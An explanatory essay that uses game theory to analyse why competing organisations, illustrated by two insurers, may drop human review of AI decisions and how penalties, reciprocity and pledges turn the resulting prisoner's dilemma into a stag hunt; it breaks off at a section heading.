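# From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt in AI delegation, and which equilibrium the parties then reach

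## What is the delegation dilemma, and what would make it a stag hunt?

An organisation that lets an AI system make decisions can have people review them before they take effect, or it can skip the review. Review takes time and money, so an organisation that drops it can gain on its competitors. The delegation dilemma arises when each organisation gains by reviewing less, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all kept their reviewers. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Many proposed remedies turn it into a stag hunt, a game in which either joint restraint or a joint race to cut review can last.

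For example, two competing insurers might use AI systems to decide claims. Each insurer is a principal, the body on whose behalf a system acts. It can restrain, meaning keep effective human review and accept the added wages and delay, or it can race, meaning delegate without effective review to gain on its competitor. A clerk who signs off on hundreds of decisions an hour does not provide effective review, so an insurer may be racing even if it advertises a human in the loop.

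Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition would lead managers to give up a check they believe in. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. Firms that keep strict oversight would then fall behind firms that cede control, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". A firm can also copy a working system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and investors will favour the business that can grow faster. Similarly, a government that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation risks losing ground to one that gives more power to AI systems. Human influence can shrink in this way because people and institutions follow their local incentives, even if no AI system seeks power and no manager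 is reckless.

This forecast has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that such gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. In the case of the two insurers, it is enough that dropping review wins customers at the present level of the technology. The more important gap here is that the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe falls on humanity at large, which is not a party to the insurers' competition. The insurers face a dilemma only if they themselves do worse when both race than when both restrain.

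*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) gives a reason why they might. Its players are individual users of AI rather than firms. Their habits range from reflective use, in which a person adopts a conclusion only after rebuilding the reasoning for it, to plain delegation, in which a person accepts the output unless they happen to notice an error. The game reduces this range to a choice between responsible use, with verification when the task requires it, and delegative use, which maximises output. If everyone is responsible, everyone can rely on what others produce. But one person's care adds almost nothing to this shared benefit, so each does better by skipping the work and relying on the care of others. When everyone does this, errors spread unnoticed and people lose the skill to catch them. Something similar could happen to insurers, whose staff may forget how to judge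 a claim, but applying the argument to firms is an extrapolation. Hila also assumes the order of the payoffs rather than measuring it.

Hila also has an explanation for why people who would rather verify may end up delegating. Once most users have switched to fast, unchecked output, those who still verify are at a disadvantage, and they switch too. Hila's name for this is delegation lock-in. A formula adapted from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technological lock-in shows how such a state can persist. With n for the number of users who delegate, the value of delegation to one of them is

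U(n) = Q(n)/C + rn

where Q is the quality of the results, C the effort they take, and r the advantage of working in the same way as each further user. Quality may rise at low levels of adoption. Past some threshold it falls, because errors multiply and fewer people can spot them, but rn keeps growing. Delegation can therefore remain attractive to each user while the results get worse for all. Hila calls the outcome sociotechnical lock-in, a state that people keep up because leaving it would cost them too much.

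### The dilemma in numbers

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, counting money, risk and reputation. A party's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other party. A choice is dominant if it is the best reply to everything the other party might do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, where no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

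A party gets R when both restrain, T when it races alone, P when both race, and S when it restrains alone. Suppose R = 6, T = 8, P = 3 and S = 0. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for insurers or anyone else. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm B restrains | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **Firm A races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

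An insurer that races alone settles claims faster, charges less and takes customers from its competitor, so its payoff is 8. The competitor still pays its reviewers but has fewer customers to cover that expense, so its payoff is 0. When both race, neither takes customers from the other, and both make errors that reviewers would have caught.

If Firm B restrains, Firm A gets 8 by racing and 6 by restraining. If Firm B races, Firm A gets 3 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is the best reply in both cases, so it is dominant, and the same holds for Firm B. Both firms therefore race and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had restrained. Joint racing is the only Nash equilibrium, and two boards that fully understand the table will still race.

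The ordering T > R > P > S defines the prisoner's dilemma. *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society* (2008) adds the condition that 2R exceed T + S, which rules out games in which two parties would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The example meets this condition, since 2R is 12 and T + S is 8. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that frames AI safety risks as games, includes an invented case with the same ordering. The strategy chief of one of two dominant AI platforms must choose between phasing in automation, with protections for human staff, and automating fully as fast as possible. Automating alone is "the huge win", phasing in alone is the worst case, and phasing in together is good for both but not the best outcome either could get.

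The inequality most open to doubt is R > P. If unreviewed systems make few serious errors, two insurers that both drop review save money, so P exceeds R and dropping the reviewers is ordinary technical progress. The insurers face a dilemma only if the errors cost them more than the reviewers did.

### A penalty on the party that races alone

Suppose now that a firm loses 3 if it races while the other restrains, but nothing if both race. This might happen because large corporate clients take some of their business away from an insurer without reviewers when the other insurer has them, but have nowhere better to go when neither does. Such a loss is a conditional penalty, because it depends on the other party's restraint. It lowers T from 8 to 5 and leaves R, P and S unchanged.

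| | Firm B restrains | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A races** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If its competitor restrains, Firm A now gets 6 by restraining and 5 by racing, so it restrains. If its competitor races, Firm A still gets 0 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it races. Neither choice is dominant any longer. The game has two equilibria in which each firm makes a definite choice: joint restraint, worth 6 to each, and joint racing, worth 3 to each. This is a stag hunt, because R exceeds T and P exceeds S. Each firm does best by matching the other, and both prefer joint restraint to joint racing.

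The penalty has to exceed 2, the gap between T and R in the original game. A penalty of 1 would leave T at 7, and racing would still be dominant. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) shows the same switch, holding R at 3, P at 1 and S at 0 while T varies between 1 and 5. The game is a stag hunt when T is below 3 and a prisoner's dilemma when T is above 3.

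Hila's paper contains both games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, it includes a table for small groups, such as the staff of a start-up, whose members choose between disclosing their use of AI, with a record of where material came from, and disclosing little. Each member does best by matching the others' choice, and everyone does best when all disclose, so the game is a stag hunt under the definition above. Hila uses the prisoner's dilemma for conflicts between private and common interests and the coordination game for groups whose members share an aim, and adds that real situations mix the two.

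The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, which Long (2019) quotes in *Escaping the State of Nature*, a thesis on cooperation among learning machines. A group of men is hunting a deer, and each must stay at his post. When a hare runs past one of them, Rousseau has no doubt that the man will chase it. In the modern version, the hunters choose between stag and hare without knowing what the others will choose. Nobody can catch the stag alone, anyone can catch a hare, and a share of the stag is worth more than a hare. In Long's numbers, a hunter gets 4 from a joint stag hunt, 0 from waiting for the stag alone, 3 from chasing a hare alone and 1 if both chase hares. A hunter who trusts his companion to stay will stay too, out of self-interest, because a share of the stag is the best he can get. But he has no assurance that his companion will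 stay, so the game is also called the assurance game. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whom Long also quotes, thinks it is a better model of the social contract than the prisoner's dilemma.

### Greed and fear

The two games differ in why anyone would race. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the names greed and fear to two gaps between payoffs. Greed is T − R, what a party gains by racing against one that restrains. Fear is P − S, what a party saves by racing when the other races too. In the original game greed is 2 and fear is 3. The conditional penalty brings greed down to −1, so that racing against a careful competitor no longer pays, and leaves fear at 3. (Greed without fear gives a third game, chicken, in which the equilibria have one party cooperating and the other defecting, as *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) sets out.)

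These words describe payoffs, and not necessarily anyone's character. A board that does not want to take its competitor's customers, and would happily agree to joint restraint, will still race in the stag hunt if it expects the competitor to race. Two insurers without reviewers look the same from outside in either game. But suppose Firm A were certain that Firm B would keep its reviewers. Firm A would still race in the prisoner's dilemma, to gain the extra 2, but in the stag hunt it would restrain without further inducement.

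Evidence that careful firms lose out when most others are careless therefore can't show whether an industry is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because both games include the fear of that loss. Kulveit and colleagues describe this fear, a low S, when they warn that firms with strict oversight may become uncompetitive. In delegation lock-in, Hila's careful users likewise suffer because most others have stopped being careful. Which game an industry is in depends on greed, meaning what a lone racer gains while everybody else is still careful. Kulveit and colleagues describe greed too, both in the first-mover advantages they see for states in military applications, economic planning and diplomacy, and in their remark that the more value a restriction on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

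### What two parties and two choices leave out

Real firms decide how much to delegate as well as whether to. An insurer might drop review of small claims and keep it for large ones, and one of Hila's five strategies is a policy of that kind. Usually, more than two firms also compete. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models both features, although it is about replacing workers rather than losing review. Each of N firms picks the share of its tasks to automate. Every automated task saves the firm s but costs the sector ℓ in lost sales, because laid-off workers spend less, and all N firms share that loss equally. Tasks get harder to automate as the share rises, at a rate k. If both of the following shares lie between 0 and 1, a firm maximising its own profit automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while the firms' combined profit is highest when each automates a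 share (s − ℓ)/k.

Some of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values give s = 0.70 and ℓ = 0.35, with the wage and k both equal to 1. The firms would then do best jointly by automating 35 per cent of their tasks. Two competing firms would automate 52.5 per cent, and seven would automate 65 per cent, because each firm bears less of the damage it does when there are more firms.

In this model, the share of tasks a firm does best to automate does not depend on what its competitors do. Over-automation is therefore dominant, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas distinguish it from a coordination failure, in which firms need only agree on an equilibrium. But the all-or-nothing prisoner's dilemma, in which the firms would do best with no automation, appears only when tasks stop getting harder to automate and ℓ exceeds s. At the illustrative values, s is twice ℓ, so the firms want some automation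 and the harm comes from the excess. Delegation may well be similar, with no clear line between restraint and racing. How far the model applies to review depends on whether one firm's errors hurt the others, for instance by making the public distrust every insurer that uses AI.

Trust is also harder in larger groups. Long quotes David Hume's observation that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow, because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people could hardly manage it. A large population can, however, settle into a mixture of strategies. Hila thinks a lasting minority of careful users could keep delegation from becoming universal, an equilibrium that the two-party tables can't represent.

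Parties also differ in what they stand to gain. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) defines greed and fear as separate inequalities for each party, and counts either motive only if both parties have it. Suppose the conditional penalty of 3 applies only to Firm A, because Firm B's clients do not care about review. Firm A's payoff from racing alone falls to 5, but Firm B's stays at 8, so racing remains dominant for Firm B. Firm A can predict this, and its best reply is to race too. Joint racing is again the only equilibrium, even though Firm A no longer has the greed motive. Such differences are hard to build into models of whole populations, as *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges for societies in which people and AI systems interact.

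Finally, the tables include only the two firms' payoffs. If the system wrongly rejects a policyholder's claim, the tables reflect that harm only to the extent that the mistake hurts the insurer. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, both workers and owners lose, and workers lose more. The disempowerment that worries Kulveit and colleagues falls almost entirely on people outside any one competition. Outsiders can also be harmed when the payoff table shows no dilemma. If both insurers earn more when both race than when both hold back, while their customers bear the errors, P exceeds R and the firms have no reason to want joint restraint.

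Where both firms do want it and the conditional penalty applies to both, each will keep its reviewers if it is confident enough that the other will too. Joint restraint pays each firm twice as much as joint racing, but a firm that restrains alone gets nothing. The higher payoff therefore does not guarantee that the insurers will reach joint restraint. Risk dominance, which ranks equilibria by how they fare when each party is unsure what the other will do, can favour a different equilibrium from the one that pays best.

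## Why do many mechanisms add cooperation without removing the race?

The conditional penalty made joint restraint an equilibrium for the two insurers, but joint racing remained one too. If its competitor restrains, an insurer compares R with T, so joint restraint is an equilibrium once R exceeds T. If its competitor races, the insurer compares S with P, so joint racing stops being an equilibrium only when S exceeds P. A mechanism that changes only R or T does not affect the comparison between S and P, so it cannot eliminate the joint-racing equilibrium, however large the change is.

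A conditional penalty changes only T. If losing corporate clients lowered a lone racer's payoff by 100 instead of 3, T would be −92, and neither insurer would drop its reviewers while its competitor kept them. But once both have dropped their reviewers, the penalty doesn't apply. Each gets 3 and would get 0 by rehiring reviewers alone, so if each is sure the other will race, the size of the penalty makes no difference. It does matter to an insurer that is unsure, because the more it would lose by racing against a careful competitor, the less confident it has to be that the competitor will restrain before it does the same.

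The two comparisons give four possible games.

| | P exceeds S | S exceeds P |
|---|---|---|
| **T exceeds R** | Prisoner's dilemma: joint racing is the only equilibrium | Chicken: one party races while the other restrains |
| **R exceeds T** | Stag hunt: joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria | Restraint is dominant: joint restraint is the only equilibrium |

A mechanism can end joint racing without producing joint restraint. Suppose a public fund compensates an insurer that restrains alone, raising its payoff S from 0 to 4 and leaving the other payoffs unchanged. If its competitor races, an insurer now gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. If its competitor restrains, it still gets 8 by racing and 6 by restraining. One insurer therefore races, while the other keeps its reviewers and collects the compensation.

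### Which payoff does a proposal change?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety, which means developing AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too. Four of the factors each correspond to one payoff in the insurers' game. The last column of the table shows how much each of these payoffs would have to change if the others kept their original values.

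| Factor | Meaning | What changes | Effect in the running game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | High gains when all cooperate | R rises | Above 8, joint restraint becomes an equilibrium |
| Low advantage | Small gains from not returning cooperation | T falls | Below 6, joint restraint becomes an equilibrium |
| Low exposure | Small losses from cooperating alone | S rises | Above 3, joint racing stops being an equilibrium |
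| Shared downside | High losses when nobody cooperates | P falls | Below 0, joint racing stops being an equilibrium |
| High trust | Confidence that others will cooperate | Beliefs only | None, because racing stays dominant |

Askell and colleagues want to turn the competition into one in which mutual cooperation is rational. This requires the payoff from mutual cooperation (R) to exceed the payoff from racing while the other party cooperates (T), as it does in a stag hunt. Shared upside and low advantage can together achieve this without changing what happens when everybody races.

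A paper whose three authors were all affiliated with OpenAI gives Risk Salon as an example of shared upside. Risk Salon hosts events where people who work on fraud, risk and compliance at different companies compare methods. If only companies with serious review take part, the exchange raises R. If companies without review can attend and learn just as much, T and P rise too, and the exchange may leave both comparisons unchanged.

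Low advantage depends partly on how much a lead is worth. A company that is first to market can gain customers who find it costly to switch, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better, because they can use the front-runner's research, know more about the market and face more settled regulation. The benefits of entering late lower T, and they also raise S, because a company that restrains itself while its competitor races ahead is a late entrant. If they were large enough, the race would end without any policy. The paper analyses more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

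Clients who care about safety can affect any of the four payoffs. Those who choose the more careful of two insurers lower T. If they bring that insurer their business, they also raise S, but joint racing remains an equilibrium until S exceeds 3. Clients who would rather go without insurance than accept an unreviewed decision also lower P, because they leave when both insurers race. These effects assume that clients can tell which insurer has effective review. Askell and colleagues expect consumers to know little about the risks of AI systems, in which case consumers cannot adjust what they are willing to pay.

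Regulation and liability can lower both T and P. A fine that every insurer without reviewers must pay is an unconditional penalty. If the fine is 4, T falls from 8 to 4 and P from 3 to −1, so restraint has the higher payoff whatever the competitor does. The regulation of facial recognition that Microsoft called for, which Askell and colleagues describe, has this form, since it would require companies generally to invest in safeguards against misuse. But liability would be a conditional penalty if a court judged an insurer negligent only for being less careful than its competitors, because two insurers without reviewers could each defend themselves by pointing to the other.

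Trust doesn't change the payoffs. In the original game, an insurer races even when it is certain that its competitor will show restraint. Meetings and transparency that build trust therefore help only where something else has already made R, the payoff from mutual restraint, higher than T, the payoff from racing while the competitor holds back.

Once R exceeds T, a temporary measure may be enough. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* describes simulations in which a planning agent watches learning programs play social dilemmas and gives them extra rewards or punishments. The programs learned to cooperate under its influence and to defect without it. In some games they kept cooperating after the planning agent was switched off, while others needed continued intervention. The running game illustrates how this difference could arise. With the clients' conditional penalty in force, a temporary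 fund that raised S to 4 would make restraint dominant. Both insurers would restrain, and they would have no reason to stop when the fund closed, because R exceeds T. In the original game, the fund would not produce joint restraint even while it was open.

### Reciprocity

The insurers compete year after year, so each can base its conduct on what the other has done. This can sustain restraint in the original game, where T is 8 and clients impose no penalty. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight an insurer gives to the next round relative to the present one. δ is low if the insurer is impatient or if the competition may soon end. A payoff of x in every round is worth x/(1 − δ) in total.

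Consider two strategies. One is to restrain until the other party races and then race for ever, which game theorists call the grim strategy. The other is to race in every round. If Firm B plays grim and Firm A does too, Firm A gets R in every round. If Firm A always races, it gets T once and P from then on. Grim is at least as good for Firm A when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

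δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4

Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.4. But if Firm B always races, a Firm A that plays grim gets S in the first round and P afterwards, whereas it would get P in every round by always racing. Grim therefore gives Firm A exactly P − S, or 3, less than always racing does, at every value of δ. So it is also an equilibrium for both insurers to always race, however patient they are.

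An insurer may not know which strategy its competitor has adopted. Risk dominance, in the symmetric case, asks which strategy does best if the competitor is equally likely to have adopted either. Adding up the payoffs against each (the factor of one half cancels), grim is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ)

The two δP/(1 − δ) terms cancel. Multiplying by 1 − δ leaves R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S), and so

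δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S) = (8 + 3 − 6 − 0)/(8 − 0) = 0.625

When δ is between 0.4 and 0.625, two insurers that expect each other to play grim can keep restraining indefinitely, but an insurer that thinks the other is equally likely to play grim or race constantly does better to race. If δ is just the chance of another round, the thresholds correspond to expected lengths of about 1.7 and 2.7 rounds.

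The table below shows average payoffs per round, which make the repeated game easier to compare with the earlier tables. The last column gives the belief threshold, which here is the lowest probability that the competitor plays grim at which an insurer should play grim too.

| δ | Both play grim | Always race against grim | Both always race | Grim against always race | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
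| 0.2 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 0.6 | None: racing is always better |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 6 | 4.875 | 3 | 1.875 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.11 |

Repetition lowers the average payoff from exploiting a competitor until it falls below 6, so it works like the conditional penalty. It also limits the damage from being exploited, because a grim insurer restrains alone only once. The exploited insurer's average payoff rises towards 3 as δ approaches 1 but never exceeds it. Very patient insurers need little trust in each other to start restraining, but they still race if they have none.

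Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, set out axioms for choosing between the equilibria of the repeated game and derive from them a critical δ strictly above the usual one. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, write the usual critical δ as g/(1 + g) and the stricter one as (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), where g is greed and ℓ is fear, each divided by R − P, the gain from moving from joint racing to joint restraint. The insurers have a greed of 2, a fear of 3 and a gain of 3, so g is 2/3 and ℓ is 1. Their critical δ is therefore 0.4 by the usual formula and 0.625 by the stricter one.

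The usual threshold for cooperation leaves out the fear of being cheated. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, object that models of collusion and of informal business relationships commonly ignore what a party gets when another cheats it. They find that, for a significant range of payoffs and discount factors, constant defection risk-dominates every cooperative equilibrium. If an insurer that restrained alone got −2 instead of 0, joint restraint would still be an equilibrium from δ = 0.4, but it would be risk-dominant only from 0.7. If S, the payoff from restraining alone, rose towards 3, the risk-dominance threshold would fall towards 0.4, because an insurer that loses less by restraining alone has less reason to worry about whether the other party will restrain too.

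A repeated game allows infinitely many strategies, but Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, justify comparing only grim and constant defection by citing a result of Blonski and Spagnolo's. If any cooperative strategy risk-dominates constant defection, grim does too, because it is the least risky cooperative strategy against a party that always defects. More forgiving strategies are riskier, and the published version of *Prisoners’ other Dilemma* predicts that parties can be more forgiving when cooperation is less risky. The threshold of 0.625 also assumes that there are only two parties and that they do not talk before playing. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a different threshold for parties who do talk first, and Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation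 in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found less cooperation in larger groups even with the usual threshold held constant.

The value of δ also depends on what counts as a round. An insurer can respond only to what it notices, and a competitor that keeps a clerk to sign off on decisions may look careful for years. If a breach takes k years to come to light, the lone racer gets 8 in each of those years before the other party responds, and δ^k replaces δ in the comparison. With an annual δ of 0.8, a two-year delay gives 0.64, just enough for restraint to be risk-dominant. A three-year delay gives 0.51, so joint restraint is still an equilibrium but no longer risk-dominant. A five-year delay gives 0.33, and grim no longer deters racing.

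A decisive lead could end the competition among AI developers, leaving no next round in which to retaliate. Askell and colleagues consider this endpoint speculative and think development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would leave more room for reciprocity.

Other mechanisms also leave the original equilibrium in place. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study repetition and three other mechanisms. Under reputation, parties change partners and see a record of what each new partner has done. Under mediation, they can let a third party choose for them, following a public plan that depends on who else has delegated to it. Under a contract, they agree on payments to each other that depend on what each does. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can support, in equilibrium, the payoffs of any outcome that gives every party more than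 some equilibrium of the original game does. For repetition and reputation, this holds if further rounds are likely enough. But they also point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium in the social dilemmas they study. If there is a contract, everyone rejects it in that equilibrium.

Their proof helps to explain why many mechanisms add cooperation without removing the race. The parties follow a plan that leads to the better outcome, and return to the old equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. This threat works because no party can gain by being the only one to leave the old equilibrium. For the same reason, parties who expect the old equilibrium from the outset will stay there. There are exceptions, as Tewolde and colleagues cite work on contracts designed so that outcomes with a low total payoff cannot persist, although those contracts can divide the gains very unequally.

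### "We will if they will"

Suppose each insurer announces that it will keep its reviewers if the other does. Neither breaks its promise if both keep their reviewers, or if both drop them, because then neither has met the other's condition. An insurer breaks its promise only by dropping its reviewers while the other keeps them. The pledges therefore don't favour joint restraint over joint racing.

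Even this assumes the insurers are honest. In the original game, if Firm B believes Firm A's pledge and keeps its reviewers, Firm A gains 2 by breaking its word. Breaking it might still hurt Firm A without formal enforcement, for example if clients and staff think less of a company that breaks a public promise. Suppose this loss of standing lowers Firm A's payoff by 4. Firm A suffers it only if it races while Firm B restrains, so it is a conditional penalty. T falls to 4, P stays at 3, and the insurers are in a stag hunt.

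An insurer could instead promise to keep its reviewers whatever its competitor does. Any racing would then break the promise, and the same loss of standing would lower P to −1 as well as T to 4. Since S is 0, the insurer would do best to keep its reviewers in every case. But a competitor that had made no such promise could safely race and get 8, leaving the careful insurer with 0. The condition "if they will" protects an insurer from that outcome, but it also lets the race continue without anyone breaking a promise.

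The insurers can also get stuck over timing. If each waits to see the other's reviewers before rehiring its own, both can wait indefinitely while honouring their pledges. Whichever rehires first gets the payoff S until the other follows. An enforceable agreement that binds nobody until everyone has signed avoids this, because a firm that signs alone gives nothing up.

Conditional pledges become easier to escape with more parties. Suppose ten insurers each promise to keep their reviewers if all nine others do. If one insurer drops its reviewers, it has broken its promise, because the other nine kept theirs. If two drop them, neither has broken its promise, since each can cite the other, and the remaining eight are free to follow. Those two would be in breach if each insurer had instead promised to keep its reviewers as long as at least seven of the nine others did. But if all ten drop their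 reviewers, nobody has broken a promise under either condition.

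## When both outcomes are stable, which should the parties expect?

With the conditional penalty of 3 in force, the two insurers are in a stag hunt where R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 0. Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, and each insurer has to decide before it can tell whether its competitor's review is effective. Game theorists call this doubt about what others will do "strategic uncertainty", and it can exist even when everyone knows all the payoffs.

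Let p be the probability that Firm A gives to Firm B's restraint. Firm A expects pR + (1 − p)S if it restrains and pT + (1 − p)P if it races. Restraint is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is what Firm A can expect to gain by matching a careful competitor, and the right side is what it can expect to lose by being careful alone. Solving for p gives the belief threshold, the lowest probability at which restraint is the better choice:

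p* = (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)) = 3/(1 + 3) = 3/4

If Firm A thinks its competitor is equally likely to show restraint or race, it expects a payoff of 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. Even if it is 70 per cent sure that its competitor will show restraint, it expects 4.2 from restraint and 4.4 from racing, so it races.

Joint restraint is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives each insurer twice as much as joint racing does. But joint racing is risk-dominant because the belief threshold for restraint is above one half. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) uses a more general measure. An equilibrium is p-dominant if playing its part is best for each party whenever that party believes with probability at least p that the others will play theirs. Joint restraint is 0.75-dominant, and joint racing is 0.25-dominant.

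The same ranking comes from comparing deviation losses, meaning what a party loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. An insurer loses 1 by leaving joint restraint and 3 by leaving joint racing. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) explain in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that the risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-party game is the one with the larger product of the two parties' losses. Here the products are 1² = 1 for joint restraint and 3² = 9 for joint racing, so joint racing is risk-dominant.

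Multiplying the losses also works when the parties have different amounts to lose. Suppose Firm A's clients impose a conditional penalty of 10 while Firm B's still impose 3. Firm A would now lose 8 by leaving joint restraint and Firm B would lose 1, so the product is 8, and joint racing remains risk-dominant. Firm A would restrain if it were only 27 per cent sure that Firm B would too, but Firm B needs to be 75 per cent sure that Firm A will.

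If both insurers face the same conditional penalty c, greater than 2, the belief threshold is 3/(c + 1). The threshold is close to 1 when the penalty is just above 2, falls to one half at 5 and one quarter at 11, and never reaches zero. Joint restraint is therefore risk-dominant only if the penalty exceeds 5. A penalty between 2 and 5 makes joint restraint stable, but each insurer would still do better to race if it knew nothing about the other's intentions.

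The threshold doesn't depend directly on how much better joint restraint is than joint racing. Suppose a careful insurer makes the public trust all insurers more, which is worth 10 to its competitor whether or not the competitor is also careful. R rises to 16 and T to 15. Joint restraint is now worth more than five times as much as joint racing, but the threshold is still 3/4 because the extra 10 gives neither insurer a reason to keep its own reviewers.

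### The case for expecting joint restraint

Many game theorists would still expect two well-informed insurers to choose restraint. Van Damme and Carlsson describe a defence of this view, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the two boards could talk, they would agree on joint restraint. Both know this, so they can act as if they had already agreed.

Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the boards reason as a group, when each board controls only its own choice. Each firm should restrain if the other will, but that does not show that either will. The same reasoning supports joint racing, because each firm should race if the other will. Van Damme and Carlsson also describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting is better only if you are at least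 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept. The two think many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined both kinds of dominance, ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance in their 1988 book on choosing between equilibria. According to van Damme and Carlsson, they knew that the justification for payoff dominance was questionable. The usual assumptions of game theory, that parties know the game and maximise their own payoffs, do not imply that the parties will reach the equilibrium that is best for all of them.

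The theory of team reasoning, which Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, drops the assumption that each party reasons only for itself. As *Cooperation fairness and team reasoning* explains, a team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". A board that reasons this way compares the outcomes for the two insurers together. They average 6 if both show restraint, 3 if both race, and 2.5 if only one races, so the board chooses joint restraint and does its part. Most theorists of team reasoning hold that no credible change in the payoffs would lead to the same recommendations, because the team is now making the decision instead of each party separately.

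Team reasoning explains how people play a simpler game very well. Two people each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Almost everybody chooses High, although individual reasoning is circular here too. But High is also risk-dominant, since it is the better choice for anyone who thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other person will choose it. The fact that people choose High therefore doesn't show that they would choose joint restraint in a stag hunt, where the better outcome is also the riskier one.

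Team reasoning also recommends restraint in the original prisoner's dilemma, where the averages are 6 for joint restraint, 4 for one of each and 3 for joint racing. If both boards reliably reasoned as a team, the insurers would need no penalty. *Team reasoning and the rational choice of payoff-dominant outcomes in games* states that choosing the payoff-dominant outcome can be rational for an agent who identifies with the group. Rival insurers have less reason to identify with a shared group than the staff of one small company do. Directors answer to their own shareholders, and boards that regularly asked what would be best for the whole industry would soon have a reason to fix prices.

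A board might still identify with the pair while doubting that its competitor does. Suppose each board does so with probability q and otherwise races, and that the boards that identify want the highest average payoff for the two firms. If those boards restrain, the expected average is

6q² + 5q(1 − q) + 3(1 − q)² = 3 − q + 4q²

This exceeds 3, the average from joint racing, when q is above 1/4. A board that cares about both firms therefore needs much less confidence than one that cares only about its own, because its restraint also benefits a competitor that races. However, its own firm still gets 0 if the competitor races. Team reasoning therefore makes a good case for joint restraint where the parties already think of themselves as a group, but gives little reason to expect it from two insurers that don't.

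### The case for expecting the race

Harsanyi and Selten's argument for risk dominance, which van Damme and Carlsson set out, is more careful than arbitrarily assuming that each insurer gives its competitor a 50 per cent chance of restraint. It starts with an outside observer who doesn't know how likely each insurer thinks its competitor is to restrain. The observer treats every belief from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and assumes that each insurer does what is best given its belief. An insurer restrains only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its competitor will, so the observer expects each to restrain with probability 1/4. If the insurers adopt this forecast, each expects a payoff of 1.5 from restraining and 3.5 from racing, so both race.

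This argument still assumes that all beliefs are equally likely. Van Damme and Carlsson call such selection rules somewhat ad hoc for that reason, although they find the formal axioms behind risk dominance convincing for games with two parties and two choices. An insurer that has watched its competitor hire two hundred claims reviewers has no reason to start from the observer's forecast. Risk dominance is a more useful guide when the parties have no such evidence.

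Harsanyi later stopped putting payoff dominance first and took risk dominance as the relevant criterion. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) proposes a way to measure how strong each party's incentive is to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium is, and selects the most likely one. His change of view removes the best-known endorsement of putting payoff dominance first, though it doesn't prove that parties will race. Models of populations that learn over time also often lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, while laboratory subjects sometimes reach one equilibrium and sometimes the other.

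### A fine that nobody knows exactly

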